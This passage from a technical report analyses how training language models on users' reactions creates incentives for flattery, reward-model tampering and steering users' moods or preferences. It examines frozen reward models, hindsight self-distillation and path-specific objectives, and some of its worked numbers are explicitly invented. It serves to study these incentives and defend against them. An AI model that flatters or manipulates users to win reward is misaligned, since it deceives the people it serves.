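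Which agent is better depends on whether a developer worries more about accidental damage to the reward function or about an agent that resists correction. Everitt and colleagues cite analyses suggesting that Q-learning may naturally ignore changes to the reward function, while some variants of SARSA, an algorithm that learns from the actions the agent actually takes, may naturally plan for them. They also discuss learning processes whose outcome the agent can't influence, which Armstrong and colleagues (2020) call uninfluenceable in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*.

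### Freezing the reward model for a round

Language model developers can get similar protection more simply by working in rounds. They freeze a reward model, train the assistant on its scores, release the assistant, and only then fit the next reward model to users' messages. Each reply gets credit only for its own score in the current round.

This scheme creates no incentive to choose a reply that tampers with the next reward model (own derivation). The current parameters Θ1 are set before the round begins, so no arrow leads to them from a reply. A reply may influence the next parameters, Θ2, through users' messages. But Θ2 affects only the scores of later rounds, which don't count as utility for this reply, so no directed path runs from the reply through Θ2 to a reward that counts. The argument doesn't need the three assumptions in the table, because every reward that counts comes before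 Θ2 exists.

The moving-schedule example shows the difference. The numbers are fictitious, and the calculations are this report's own. Suppose the assistant can write a reply that encourages the user to begin every message with thanks. The present reward model scores this reply 0.70 and the flattering reply 0.75. Users keep the habit, so the next reward model, fitted to their messages, scores every reply 0.15 higher. In the second round the assistant flatters, whichever reply it gave in the first.

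| What counts towards the first reply | Flattering reply | Habit-forming reply |
|---|---|---|
| Both rounds, each scored by its own reward model | 0.75 + 0.75 = 1.50 | 0.70 + 0.90 = 1.60 |
| Both rounds, scored by the first reward model | 0.75 + 0.75 = 1.50 | 0.70 + 0.75 = 1.45 |
| The first round only | 0.75 | 0.70 |

The habit-forming reply is better only in the top row, where a change to the reward model can pay.

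Tampering works here because the habit lasts beyond the conversation. If each round had new users, and the reward model perfectly fitted their reactions to every possible reply, the assistant's choices in one round wouldn't change the next reward model. The average reaction to a given reply would be the same however often the assistant had written it. Real reward models don't fit reactions perfectly, because users can't react to replies the assistant never tries, and the model has to generalise from few examples, such as the 572 complaints about refusals.

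### A perfect fit still favours flattery

Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that preventing tampering does not solve the problem of specifying a good reward function. The problem is severe for a reward model fitted to users' reactions. The derivation below, which is this report's own, shows this using only the numbers from the moving-schedule example.

Suppose a developer collects many users' reactions to the honest and the flattering reply and fits a reward model r that minimises the average squared error

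E[(r(H, A) − R(M))²],

where R(M) is 1 if the user writes thanks and 0 otherwise. For a given conversation and reply, the prediction with the smallest error is the average reward that followed. A perfect fit therefore gives

r(H, a) = E[R(M) | H, a] = Q(H, a),

where Q is the average reward of a reply, as in the calculation of the gradient for live users. The fitted model scores the honest reply at 0.65 and the flattering reply at 0.75.

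As with any fixed reward model, no path leads through the live user to the reward, so there is no instrumental control incentive on Z. The optimal reply is still flattery, because the model's predictions include the effect that earlier flattering replies had on the users who reacted to them.

On average, training with the fitted model also takes the same course as training with live users. Every policy has the same expected reward in both cases, so the gradient is the same too. The fitted model only removes the random variation between users, which makes training towards flattery steadier.

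The result doesn't depend on squared error. A model that predicts the probability of thanks and minimises the usual logarithmic loss has the same optimum. WildReward has four levels of satisfaction, and its score is

1 + P(y > 1) + P(y > 2) + P(y > 3),

where y is the level of the user's reaction. If the three probabilities are 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2, for example, the score is 2.8. Peng and colleagues describe this score as the expected value of the predicted feedback, so it averages over whatever caused the feedback, including any effect the reply had on the user's mood.

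The average also preserves useful effects. When Peng and colleagues used WildReward to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model's average score on six standard tests rose from 58.1 to 62.6, and its score on school mathematics problems from 83.6 to 87.9. None of those tests measured whether the model had become more flattering.

The equality holds only if the data cover both replies and if users still react as they did when the developer collected the data. Real reward models are also imperfect, but the heart-emoji predictor that Han and colleagues trained shows that one can follow live reactions closely. They used it to score ten versions of the assistant on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts, and the average predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with how often users sent hearts in live tests. The same predictor appeared to be poor at telling factual replies from non-factual ones. A correlation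 across versions doesn't establish that the predictor was right about individual replies, but it suggests that the predictions largely reflect whatever makes users send hearts, whether accuracy or charm.

Freezing also fails to help when the user doesn't know whether the task succeeded. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) fine-tuned small language models every night on the day's attempts that a separate judge had accepted. The judge, also a small language model, read the simulated user's request and reaction but not the assistant's work. The judge stayed frozen, so the assistant couldn't change how the judge read reactions.

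In a customer-service test, the customer saw the conversation but not the company's database. The judge read the customers' reactions correctly, but 80% of the attempts it accepted were failures for which the customer had thanked the assistant. This judge scored each attempt from the customer's reaction to it, so a causal path still ran from the attempt through the user to the score. Freezing the judge removed only the path to later versions of the judge.

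To make a different reply optimal, the developer has to change what the reward model predicts. For example, the model could predict the reaction of a user whom the reply hasn't influenced.

### Reinforcement Learning from Human Interaction

In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) use people's messages both to improve individual replies and to adapt a reward model to each user, an approach they call Reinforcement Learning from Human Interaction. They also start from WildChat, using a language model to classify every user message in it.

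| Type of message | Share of user messages |
|---|---|
| Initial request | 27.07% |
| New request | 40.40% |
| New attempt with feedback | 26.51% |
| New attempt without feedback | 4.77% |
| Positive feedback | 1.25% |

Jin and colleagues base their user-guided rewrites on the new attempts with feedback. If a user asks for an essay and then says it is too short, a language model uses that message to rewrite the essay. The rewrite becomes the preferred reply and the original the rejected one. The researchers then apply direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred reply more likely relative to the rejected one.

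Jin and colleagues' other method, user-based rewards, also works for requests that users didn't follow up on. A language model reads a user's past messages and writes a persona, a list of up to five points about how that person likes the assistant to respond. The assistant then writes 64 replies to a request, and a reward model uses the persona to score them. The highest- and lowest-scoring replies form a pair for DPO.

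Jin and colleagues used an existing reward model, Athene-RM-8B, and didn't train it on these conversations. Users' messages change its scores only because the persona is part of its input. In causal terms, the persona corresponds to the reward parameter Θ, since it comes from earlier messages and determines how the reward model scores later replies (own comparison).

Jin and colleagues kept English conversations from people with three to 100 conversations and set aside part of the data for testing. In the tests, a language model compared new replies with ChatGPT's original ones and judged which the user would prefer.

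| Model | Wins on fit to the persona | Wins overall |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct before training | 38.2% | 32.5% |
| Reward model without personas | 52.7% | 47.9% |
| User-based rewards | 61.0% | 51.3% |
| User-guided rewrites | 54.6% | 52.0% |
| User-guided rewrites, with the persona also shown when answering | 62.5% | 54.9% |

Ten people also compared replies and preferred the model trained with rewrites to the original Llama model 72.6% of the time, and the one trained with user-based rewards 74.0% of the time. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a standard test of following instructions, the model trained with user-based rewards scored 77.9%, against 77.0% for the same training without personas. Most of the gain on AlpacaEval therefore came from the existing reward model, and the personas mainly helped match individual tastes.

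To study reasoning, Jin and colleagues simulated users who told the model which step of a mathematics solution was wrong but didn't correct it. Training on rewrites of 10,000 faulty solutions raised average accuracy on four tests from 26.5% to 31.8%. This is some evidence that a follow-up message can carry information about the task as well as the user's satisfaction.

Users' messages were much less useful without filtering by reward models. Unfiltered rewrites improved the results of the user-based tests by only 2.5 points, compared with 23.4 points for filtered ones. The filter discards a rewrite if it scores lower than the original under the persona, so it can remove rewrites based on harmful or misguided feedback. It would not protect against flattery if the persona already called for it.

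The judge in these tests used a summary of the user's preferences made in the same way as the training personas. The results therefore measure how well a model fits such a summary, not whether its replies left the user better informed or changed what the user wanted. In a sample of 5,000 users, 84.5% preferred a serious, formal tone and 4.9% a casual and friendly one, so most users' personas might even discourage warm praise.

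### From logged conversations to a live loop

The model also had no opportunity to influence the users whose messages trained it, because WildChat users were answering ChatGPT. To avoid training on ChatGPT's text, Jin and colleagues kept only the users' messages and had Llama write new replies. Users' follow-ups are therefore reactions to replies that the trained model didn't write, so no arrow leads from the model's reply to the user's state (own derivation). The drawback is that a user may be complaining about a fault that Llama's reply doesn't have.

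Jin and colleagues would like to update a model continually on its own conversations, which they believe would bring major gains over training on fixed data. They also expect people to give more feedback once they know that models learn from it. Peng and colleagues likewise call for reward models that develop along with new conversations.

Moving to a live loop adds arrows to the diagram (own derivation).

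| Causal link | Logged conversations | Live loop |
|---|---|---|
| From the trained model's reply to the user's state and next message | No | Yes |
| From the user's messages to the persona or reward model | Yes | Yes |
| From the trained model's reply, through the user, to later rewards | No | Yes |

Suppose the user with the moving schedule gets a flattering reply and writes that they love how encouraging the assistant is. The next summary of their preferences might list encouragement, and the reward model would then score flattering replies to that user higher. This path, A1 → Z1 → M1 → persona → R2, creates an incentive if the first reply gets credit for R2. The incentive disappears if the developer fixes every persona and reward model before a round and keeps credit within that round. With user-guided rewrites, the live user's message would also help determine the preferred version of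 the reply it answers.

Even without an incentive to control the user, the reward model can drift (own example). Suppose that after a round of flattery, users find corrections harder to take, so an honest reply leaves them content with probability 0.3 instead of 0.4. The chance of thanks for honesty falls to 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.15 = 0.60. If the chance of thanks for flattery is still 0.75, the next reward model scores flattery 0.15 above honesty instead of 0.10. The next round of training then pushes harder towards flattery, even though no reply got credit for changing the users.

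Meta has run a similar loop on a large scale. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes 15 generations of a model that plays AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. In each cycle, the company collected conversations with the current version, trained reward models, used them to train a new version, then tested and released it. The main reward came from trained annotators who compared replies. Other models predicted users' behaviour, such as whether a person would continue the conversation within ten minutes.

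Nie and colleagues considered the behavioural data too noisy for the main reward. They used only the predictions of continued conversation and thumbs-up reactions, and only to choose training examples. This limits how strongly a user's reaction to one version could influence the next, but the causal path remains.

The company also judged new versions by how much people used them. In week-long tests after the public launch, seven of eight new versions raised engagement over the version they were compared with, by up to 19.4% on a measure of engagement depth. Those tests can't show whether the increases came from better conversations or from greater attachment to the characters. Choosing versions by engagement could also favour those that influence users in lasting ways, even if no single training round rewards that influence, as in the population experiments by Krueger and colleagues.

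## Using the next message as a hint about a better reply

Users often say in their next message what was wrong with the last reply, but reducing that message to a score loses the detail. Hindsight distillation keeps the detail. The trainer shows a model what happened after a reply, checks how the model would have answered with that information, and trains it to answer more like that without the information. Whether the assistant can gain by provoking a convenient hint depends on a detail of the update that the published proof leaves out.

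The idea of judging an action by what followed it predates chat models. *Hindsight Credit Assignment* (2019) proposed using a known outcome to estimate how relevant an earlier choice was to it. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) applied a related idea to language models in a method called Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO). In one example, a model writes a Python function that returns the numbers from 1 to n, and the feedback is "Don't include n." When the same model processes its program again with that feedback included, it gives a lower probability to the few tokens (words or parts of words) that caused the mistake. The model is its own teacher, so the method needs neither a stronger model nor a reward model.

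### From a follow-up to a score for every token

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, replaced error messages with whatever the user wrote next. The hint method in OpenClaw-RL rests on the same principle. Their procedure has five steps:

1. The assistant reads the conversation H and writes a reply a, and the trainer records the probability of each token.
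2. The user answers with a message m.
3. The trainer adds m to the original prompt, labelled as a future user message that should guide the answer.
4. The same model recomputes the probability of every token in the original reply. It doesn't write a new one.
5. Training makes a token more likely if its probability rose and less likely if it fell.

The size of the change for token i is its advantage,

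d_i = log [π(a_i | H, m, a_<i) / π(a_i | H, a_<i)],

where π is the model's probability and a_<i stands for the tokens before a_i. During an update, the trainer treats d_i as a fixed number.

In the paper's example, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only YES or NO. The assistant writes "YES, water is wet." and the user objects that they said YES or NO only. Suppose, using invented numbers, that this objection lowers the probability of the comma after YES from 0.60 to 0.05 and raises the probability of YES from 0.50 to 0.55. The comma's advantage is then log(0.05/0.60) = −2.48, and the advantage of YES is +0.10. A single score for the whole reply would have penalized the correct word along with the unwanted ones.

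Kleine Buening and colleagues also looked at the advantages in 24 sample interactions. When the user's next message was unrelated to the reply, such as a sum to work out after a request for an email, the advantages were close to zero. Some were weakly positive, as if the user had mildly approved. A reply that distracts a user from complaining could therefore escape a penalty (own inference).

### What the training improved

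The main experiment used WildFeedback, a selection from WildChat that favours conversations in which users react to the replies. Kleine Buening and colleagues removed conversations without a follow-up, which left 14,000 conversations containing about 50,000 interactions, each made up of a history, a reply and the next message. The replies came from GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, not from the models being trained.

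| Test | Qwen3-4B, before → after | Qwen3-8B, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, general instructions | 37.9 → 46.1 | 49.3 → 51.9 |
| IFEval, instructions a program can check | 81.9 → 83.2 | 83.9 → 85.0 |
| ArenaHard-v2, mathematics and coding | 9.0 → 7.8 | 14.0 → 15.5 |
| ArenaHard-v2, creative writing | 8.0 → 7.9 | 13.7 → 16.2 |
| MMLU-Pro, knowledge | 58.1 → 58.0 | 62.5 → 63.3 |

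The smaller model got worse at mathematics and coding, perhaps because it was less able to interpret the hints. Two versions of another model, Olmo3-7B, mostly improved by small amounts. Qwen3-8B still improved on the first two tests when a random sample of WildChat replaced the selected conversations, but its score on mathematics and coding fell from 14.0 to 13.4.

When Kleine Buening and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B simply to imitate the logged replies, its AlpacaEval score fell to 18.9, so the gains did not come from copying those replies.

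In a second set of experiments, the assistant learned from reactions to its own replies. A language model played a user who wanted short, casual summaries for beginners. After 50 interactions, a judge preferred the trained assistant's summaries to the original model's more than 85% of the time. After 200 interactions, the figure was more than 95%. In another run, the experimenters reversed the user's preference after 250 interactions, and the assistant soon adapted to the new one.

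None of these tests measured manipulation. Kleine Buening and colleagues also ran TruthfulQA, and Qwen3-8B's score barely changed, but that benchmark tests whether a model endorses common misconceptions, not how its replies affect a reader. The researchers labelled one simulated user's profile as being about sycophancy, but it described a dislike of filler praise in openings such as "Good question." The simulated users had fixed profiles, so no reply could change what they wanted, and the researchers told the judge not to consider factual accuracy.

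The paper warns that users' messages could reward evasive or misleading replies and that users might steer a model towards unsafe behaviour. The experiments do not settle whether the model would also learn to steer the user.

### Whether a reply gets credit for the message it caused

The advantage replaces the reward R in the diagram, and it depends on m. If the trainer credits the assistant's reply with the advantage computed from the user's follow-up to that reply, the path A → Z → M → advantage remains (own derivation). The assistant can then gain by putting the user in a state where they write a message that makes the reply look good in hindsight. Using only the next message doesn't remove this path, since it lies within one turn.

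There is another way to use the same message. At each position, the trainer can compare all the tokens the model might have written, raising those that the hint favours and lowering the rest. The message stays the same for every candidate. A token then gets no credit for having caused the message, because its rivals are judged against that message too. (Decoupled approval separates judgement from influence in a similar way, by having a person judge an action other than the one carried out.)

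To write down the difference, treat a whole reply as one token. Let b be a candidate reply, let d(b, m) be its advantage given message m, and let P̄(m) be how often users write m across all the replies the model currently gives. The average credit for b is

- Σ P(m | H, b) · d(b, m) if b is credited only with the messages it causes
- Σ P̄(m) · d(b, m) if all candidates face the same messages.

The sums run over all possible messages. The first expression contains P(m | H, b), which is the reply's influence on the user. The second replaces this with P̄(m), which the update treats as fixed.

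The moving-schedule example shows that the choice can reverse the direction of training. As before, users thank the model with probability 0.65 after the honest reply and 0.75 after the flattering one. The model gives each of these replies with probability 0.30 and some other reply with probability 0.40. Users thank it for these other replies with probability 0.70, so the overall rate of thanks is also 0.70. The hindsight probabilities are invented, and the calculations are this report's own.

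| | Honest reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| Probability before reading the message | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Probability after reading thanks | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Probability after reading any other message | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| Advantage given thanks | +0.182 | +0.182 |
| Advantage given any other message | −0.405 | −0.511 |
| Average credit, each reply with its own messages | −0.023 | +0.009 |
| Average credit, all replies with the same messages | +0.006 | −0.026 |

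After seeing the user's next message, the model never scores flattery above honesty, and it scores flattery lower when the user isn't thankful. Yet training favours flattery if each reply is scored on the messages that follow it, because flattery prevents some of the messages that would have lowered its score. If all replies are scored on the same messages, training favours honesty.

The same conclusion follows from the definition of an instrumental control incentive. If the user's state were what it would have been after the honest reply, the flattering reply would earn thanks with probability 0.50, and its average credit in the first scheme would fall from +0.009 to −0.164. In the second scheme, the credit doesn't depend on the candidate's effect on the user.

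### The lemma that treats the two schemes as equal

Kleine Buening and colleagues present the schemes as two versions of one method. They state in Lemma B.1 that crediting the sampled token alone gives an unbiased estimate of the full comparison, so the two would give the same update on average. They used the sampled version in their experiments because it is simpler.

The proof averages over the token at each position, using the model's own probabilities π(a_i | H, a_<i), while holding the follow-up fixed. This is correct if the follow-up doesn't depend on the token, given the conversation and the earlier tokens, or if the trainer fixes the follow-up in advance and then samples a reply to compare with it.

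A live user writes the message after reading the reply, so the message carries information about which reply it was. In the example, 32.1% of the conversations that end in thanks contain the flattering reply and 27.9% the honest one. Among the other conversations, the figures are 25% and 35%. The lemma's proof would use 30% in all four places. The equivalence therefore fails when the follow-up depends on the token, and the gap for a candidate b is

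Σ [P(m | H, b) − P̄(m)] · d(b, m),

which is exactly the credit for its influence on the message (own derivation).

Mesnard, Weber and colleagues (2020) had already explained in *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* that using later information to judge an action generally biases the update if the action affected that information. In their example, Alice plays football badly but wins because her new teammate Megan is strong. Taking Megan's skill into account is safe because Alice's play didn't cause it. They prove that no correction is needed if the later information is independent of the action in the given situation. Otherwise, the candidates must be weighted by their probabilities given that information, which are the 32.1% and 27.9% in the chat.

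Correcting the bias in this case would restore the credit for influencing the user. The comparison with a fixed message is the safer version to keep, even though its objective differs from that of the sampled version.

Comparing the student's and teacher's probabilities for many candidate tokens is practical. Hübotter and colleagues do this, and suggest keeping only the 100 or so most likely tokens to save memory. They note that the gradient treats the distribution that produced the reply as fixed. They also tried a version that accounts for how early tokens change later ones, and found no measurable gain. With a live user, that version would reopen the causal path through the user, because it credits the start of a reply with later comparisons that depend on a message the reply helped to cause (own inference).

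The comparison with a fixed message can still let flattery spread from one update to the next, even though no reply is credited for producing praise. Suppose users praise the assistant for being encouraging in 80% of their messages after flattery and 10% after honesty. If the assistant flatters half the time, 45% of all messages contain such praise. If it flatters 80% of the time, 66% do. Each such message may lead the teacher to favour encouraging replies (own example).

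The models trained on WildFeedback couldn't influence the users in its logged conversations, and the same was true of the logged conversations that Jin and colleagues used. But the data can still pass on the influence of the models that wrote the replies. If the trainer gives a logged token an advantage based on the user's next message, training can favour wording that won users over in the past, much as a reward model fitted to past reactions does (own inference).

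### Whether the method maximizes what the user wants

Kleine Buening and colleagues offer a reason to expect good results from the method. Under idealized assumptions, they argue, it implicitly maximizes the user's latent reward, a number for how much the user values each reply that nobody observes directly. Their argument assumes that the user chooses messages according to

P(m | H, a) ∝ p(m | H) · exp(r(H, a, m)),

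where p(m | H) is how likely the message was before the reply and r(H, a, m) is how much the user gains by sending it after reply a. More valuable messages are more likely, though the user doesn't always pick the best one. The other assumption is that the model uses the message as Bayes' rule would, as evidence about which reply came before it:

π(a | H, m) ∝ π(a | H) · P(m | H, a).

Averaged over the user's messages, the advantage of the whole reply is then

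r(H, a) − log N(H, a),

where r(H, a) is the average of r(H, a, m) and N(H, a) is the number that makes the message probabilities add up to 1. Kleine Buening and colleagues describe this as the user's reward up to a normalization term.

That term depends on the reply, so it can't be ignored when comparing replies (own derivation). Suppose one reply leaves the user 5 units better off than another, whatever the user writes next. Its r(H, a) is higher by 5, but so is log N(H, a), so both replies have the same advantage. The method would give no credit for this kind of benefit, although it may be what the user cares about most.

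Under these assumptions, the remaining quantity measures how far a reply shifts the distribution of the user's messages from p(m | H). Bayes' rule also requires p(m | H) to be the average message distribution under the model's current replies. The average advantage over all replies is then the mutual information between the reply and the next message, which measures how much one reveals about the other. The update that credits each reply with the messages that follow it follows the gradient of this mutual information (own derivation).

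Researchers have used such a reward on purpose. *Variational Intrinsic Control* (2016) trains agents on a log-ratio of the same form, which compares the probability of a choice given its outcome with its probability beforehand. *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2015) defines an agent's empowerment as the largest mutual information it can achieve between its actions and the state that follows. According to *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), rewarding this quantity encourages an agent to reach varied future states, each predictable from the action. In a chat, that would mean having a large and reliable effect on what the user writes, whether or not the user likes it.

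Suppose the assistant gives the honest, flattering and rude replies to the moving schedule equally often, and the rude one earns thanks only 5% of the time. Under the two assumptions, the average advantage is 0.06 for honesty, 0.15 for flattery and 0.47 for rudeness (own calculation). The rude reply has the highest advantage, even though it rarely earns thanks, because it has the most distinctive effect on the next message.

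Real models don't seem to behave this way, because they don't use the message as Bayes' rule requires. In one sample interaction, a user asked for an email draft to be rewritten in a formal tone, and the informal words got large negative advantages. Under Bayes' rule, those words should have got positive ones, since people are more likely to ask for a formal version after an informal draft. The model is prompted to use the message as guidance, and it apparently favours an answer that would have satisfied the request. The method's successes therefore come from behaviour that the second assumption rules out (own inference). Kleine Buening and colleagues call their assumptions clearly idealized.

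The argument also assumes that the user has one set of wants to discover. If the reply changes the user's state Z, the message expresses what the user wants afterwards. Someone who asked for a workable moving plan may, after some praise, write that they mostly need encouragement. The formula still applies, because r depends on the reply, but it now describes what the influenced user wants. In the example by Carroll and colleagues, a system turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist. In both cases, a high reward under the new preferences doesn't show that the system served the old ones.

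The experiment with the reversed preference shows how little the method can do about this. The assistant adapted quickly when the experimenters changed what the user wanted. If its own replies had caused the change, the user's messages could have been identical, and the assistant would have adapted just as quickly when trained on them (own inference).

### Later ways of using the feedback

In *Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters* (October 2026), Guo, Liu and colleagues questioned whether showing the teacher the feedback is enough. Their method, SELF, also trains the model to predict the feedback from the conversation and the action. They tested it on agents that use tools and write code, where feedback includes tool outputs and error messages.

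On simulated retail customer service, Qwen3-4B-Instruct completed 27.2% of tasks within four attempts before training, 30.4% after SDPO and 38.7% after SELF. Much of the difference came from the teacher. Even when given the feedback, the teacher solved only 30.1% of tasks if training left out prediction, compared with 46.7% if training included it. Adding the correct answers and explicit labels of success or failure to SDPO's feedback lowered its result to 22.5%. A model may therefore fail to use a hint well even when the hint contains all the necessary information.

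SDPO also lowered general ability in these tests, for example from 34.4 to 31.0 on MMLU-Pro, whereas SELF left it almost unchanged. Kleine Buening and colleagues had found no such loss, but they trained on conversations rather than on tool use.

SELF compares the teacher and student over the whole vocabulary and holds the recorded actions and feedback fixed during each update, so a token gets no credit for causing the feedback. Learning to predict feedback doesn't reward the model for causing it either, since the action is already in the record. With a human user, however, the same training would teach the model how people react to each kind of reply, and the model could use that knowledge if another part of its training gave it an incentive to influence them (own inference).

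Some other methods combine hints with rewards. *AHEAD* (2026) adds the token-level signal to a reward that compares several attempts at the same task. In RLSD, as *H²SD* (2026) describes it, the reward determines whether a token becomes more or less likely, and the hint affects only the size of the change. If that reward comes from a test of the task, a message from a flattered user can't make a penalized token more likely, though it can still affect how much each token's probability changes. If the reward comes from the user's message, the original path through the user's state remains (own inference).

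*Multi-Turn Agent Self-Distillation with Compressed Hindsight* (2026) condenses what happened later in an interaction into a hint for each turn. This could help an assistant learn from a mistake that shows up only several messages later, such as the van that arrives before the keys. The hint also lets later messages affect the credit for an earlier reply. If the trainer credits only the sampled tokens, this restores the paths through later turns that a one-turn objective had removed (own derivation).

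## Scoring the reply as if the user's state had not changed

A user's thanks after a flattering reply reflect both the help they got and the mood the praise left them in. A developer could try to reward only the help by estimating what the user would have written if the reply had not changed their mood. The redesign that rewards a recommender for predicted clicks uses the same idea, but only part of that redesign applies to chat.

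### The recommender and its redesign

In the recommender that Everitt and colleagues redesigned, posts change the user's opinions, and those opinions affect the clicks that serve as the reward. Carey and colleagues point out that the incentive to control opinions requires both links. A designer can't do much about the link from posts to opinions, so the redesign removes the link from influenced opinions to the reward.

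A reader's comment on *Counterfactual control incentives* (Armstrong and Gorman, 2021), a post that criticizes the redesign, gives an example of how the redesign can help. A recommender lines up five posts, each with a link to the next. The user clicks on a cat post with probability 0.5. They click on a first panda post with probability 0.4, but it makes them so fond of pandas that they click on every later one. Five panda posts therefore get 2.0 clicks on average, and five cat posts get about 0.97 (own arithmetic). The redesigned recommender scores the panda posts by the user's original taste, which gives 0.66 clicks, so it shows the cat posts.

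The same reader warned that the redesigned recommender can still change users' opinions. If every available post changes people's minds about something, opinions will shift whichever post the recommender chooses.

Carey and colleagues suggest keeping the influence out of the predictions by using a model that treats posts as independent of one another, or one that learns from users who each saw a single post. The commenter replied that posts aren't independent in practice, and that using one post per user would leave so little data that recommendations might get much worse. Accurately modeling one person's original opinions from their past clicks is also hard. A real system has to pool clicks from many users, which makes it hard to separate opinions before a post from opinions after it.

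### Why one reply per user isn't enough

In a chat, the reply corresponds to the posts, the user's state after reading it to the influenced opinions, and the next message to the clicks. The redesigned reward would be based on the next message a model predicts the user would send if they were still in Z0, their state before the reply.

Data from users who each saw one post can help a recommender because people usually decide whether to click before they have read the post. But people write their next message after reading the reply, so even the first reply a user gets has already affected them by the time they respond (own derivation). A model trained on reactions to first replies would therefore still favour flattery in the moving-schedule example, as an ordinary fitted reward model does.

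A developer therefore has to separate the reply's effect on the schedule from its effect on the user's mood.

### Path-specific objectives

Farquhar and colleagues separate such effects with a path-specific objective, which counts only the effects of an action that reach the reward along chosen paths. The designer decides which part of the world, Z, is delicate and picks a default action ā. The score of an action a is then

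E[U_{a, Z_ā}] − E[U_ā].

The first term is the expected utility if the agent chose a but Z took the value it would have had under ā. The second is the ordinary expected utility of the default action. It is the same for every a, so it doesn't affect which action is best.

If the default is the honest reply to the moving schedule, flattery scores −0.15 and honesty scores 0, because the objective includes the unfixed schedule but not the user's better mood (own derivation).

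The developer can also directly set the mood used in scoring. Suppose the score treats half of all users as content, whichever reply they got. The chance of thanks from mood alone is then 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.55. Flattery adds nothing, so it scores 0.55. The honest reply adds 0.15 for the repaired schedule and scores 0.70, so training favours it.

In the diagram for the new objective, no arrow leads from A to Z, because the mood used in the score no longer depends on the reply. This removes the path A → Z → M → R but leaves A → T → M → R. By the path criterion, there is therefore no instrumental control incentive on Z.

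Farquhar and colleagues prove this for agents that act over many steps. The designer then also has to remove the arrows from the rest of the world to later delicate states, because the agent could otherwise influence those states indirectly. Farquhar and colleagues read the incentives from the modified diagram because the trained agent is optimal for that diagram. In the real world the arrow from A to Z remains, so the user's mood may still change as a side effect.

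In their later overview, Everitt and colleagues imagine that the agent has two copies of its decision, one that has its effects only through a chosen variable and one that has all the other effects. I compare this to a path-specific objective, where the designer sets the copy that affects the user's mood and training chooses only the other one.

### Choosing the user's natural state

The score depends on what the designer takes to be the natural state of Z, meaning the state it would have been in without the agent's influence. Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to choose it:

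- A policy baseline uses the state that would have resulted if a trusted policy had been acting. For a chat, this could be the user's mood after a plain reply from an older assistant.
- A state baseline uses a rule for how the state usually develops. A developer might know, for example, that some uneasy users cheer up between messages.
- A fixed state uses the state as it was at the start, such as the user's mood before reading the reply.

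They consider the policy baseline the most principled, but it requires a simulation good enough to show how the whole system would have developed. The fixed state requires only a record of the initial state and suits states that change little.

The table applies the three choices to the moving schedule. It assumes that half the users are content beforehand, that a tenth of the uneasy ones cheer up without help, and that the trusted assistant would have given the honest reply. The numbers are this report's own.

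| Natural state | Chance that the user is content | Honest reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed state | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| State baseline | 0.55 | 0.725 | 0.575 |
| Policy baseline | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| None (ordinary training) | 0.40 after honesty, 0.90 after flattery | 0.65 | 0.75 |

Honesty scores 0.15 higher whichever natural state the designer picks, because the effects of mood and repair are additive in this example. They may not be additive for real users. Suppose a repaired schedule raises the chance of thanks by 0.25 if the user is content, but lowers it by 0.05 if they are uneasy and resent the correction (own example). If half the users are naturally content, honesty scores 0.10 higher. If only a tenth are, it scores 0.02 lower, and the assistant would leave the schedule unrepaired even though it had no incentive to control anyone's mood. The choice of natural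 state could therefore matter a lot for an assistant whose users are mostly upset when they arrive.

The natural state must not depend on anything the agent's action affects, or the incentive comes back. It also shouldn't depend on the policy being trained, because the usual proofs that training converges would no longer apply.

Several earlier proposals fit this scheme. Farquhar and colleagues classify current-reward-function optimization and the frozen model of a user's preferences as fixed states, and decoupled approval and counterfactual reward functions as policy baselines. In a 2016 proposal by Taylor, an agent also maximizes a quantity while ignoring the effects its actions have through some channel, but Taylor mostly considers single decisions.

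### What the developer has to measure

For the moving schedule, the path-specific score of a reply is

Σ P̄(z | H) · P(t | H, a) · P(m | z, t) · R(m),

where the sum runs over all user states z, task results t and messages m (own derivation). This is the formula for the average reward Q with one change. The natural distribution P̄(z | H) replaces P(z | H, a), which describes how the reply affects the user.

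The developer can estimate P(t | H, a) by checking whether each reply solves the problem. Estimating P(m | z, t), the chance of each message from a user in a given mood with a given result, is much harder because nobody can see the mood. The developer can't infer it from the message either. If every thank-you counted as proof of contentment, the developer could not use the data to estimate how often uneasy users say thanks for a repair. The developer has to measure the mood separately, for example by surveying some users briefly before they write back.

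Farquhar and colleagues say that a designer must at least partly observe the delicate state, and that this can be hard for psychological states such as beliefs. Part of the state can stay hidden from the agent, as long as the designer knows it and can use it to compute the score.

Farquhar and colleagues explain that, except for effects within one time step, even experiments with perfect measurements cannot identify these path-specific effects without further assumptions. They cite a 2005 theorem by Avin, Shpitser and Pearl. The difficulty arises when the action affects a variable that then affects the outcome along both a path that counts toward the score and one that doesn't. Computing the score then requires the variable to have two values at once, one for each path, which no experiment can produce.

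In the simple diagram, a single chat turn is one time step, and the reply affects the schedule and the mood through separate arrows. A developer could assign replies at random, record the mood, the result and the message, and calculate the score from the averages. This still assumes that nothing unrecorded affects both the mood and the message (own inference). For instance, habitually polite people might report being content and write thanks whatever their mood.

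The simple diagram has no arrow from T to Z, but it probably should, because a user who sees that the van now comes after the keys may feel relieved. With that arrow, the repair affects the message directly, which counts, and through the user's relief, which doesn't. This is the situation in the theorem, and it arises within one turn (own derivation).

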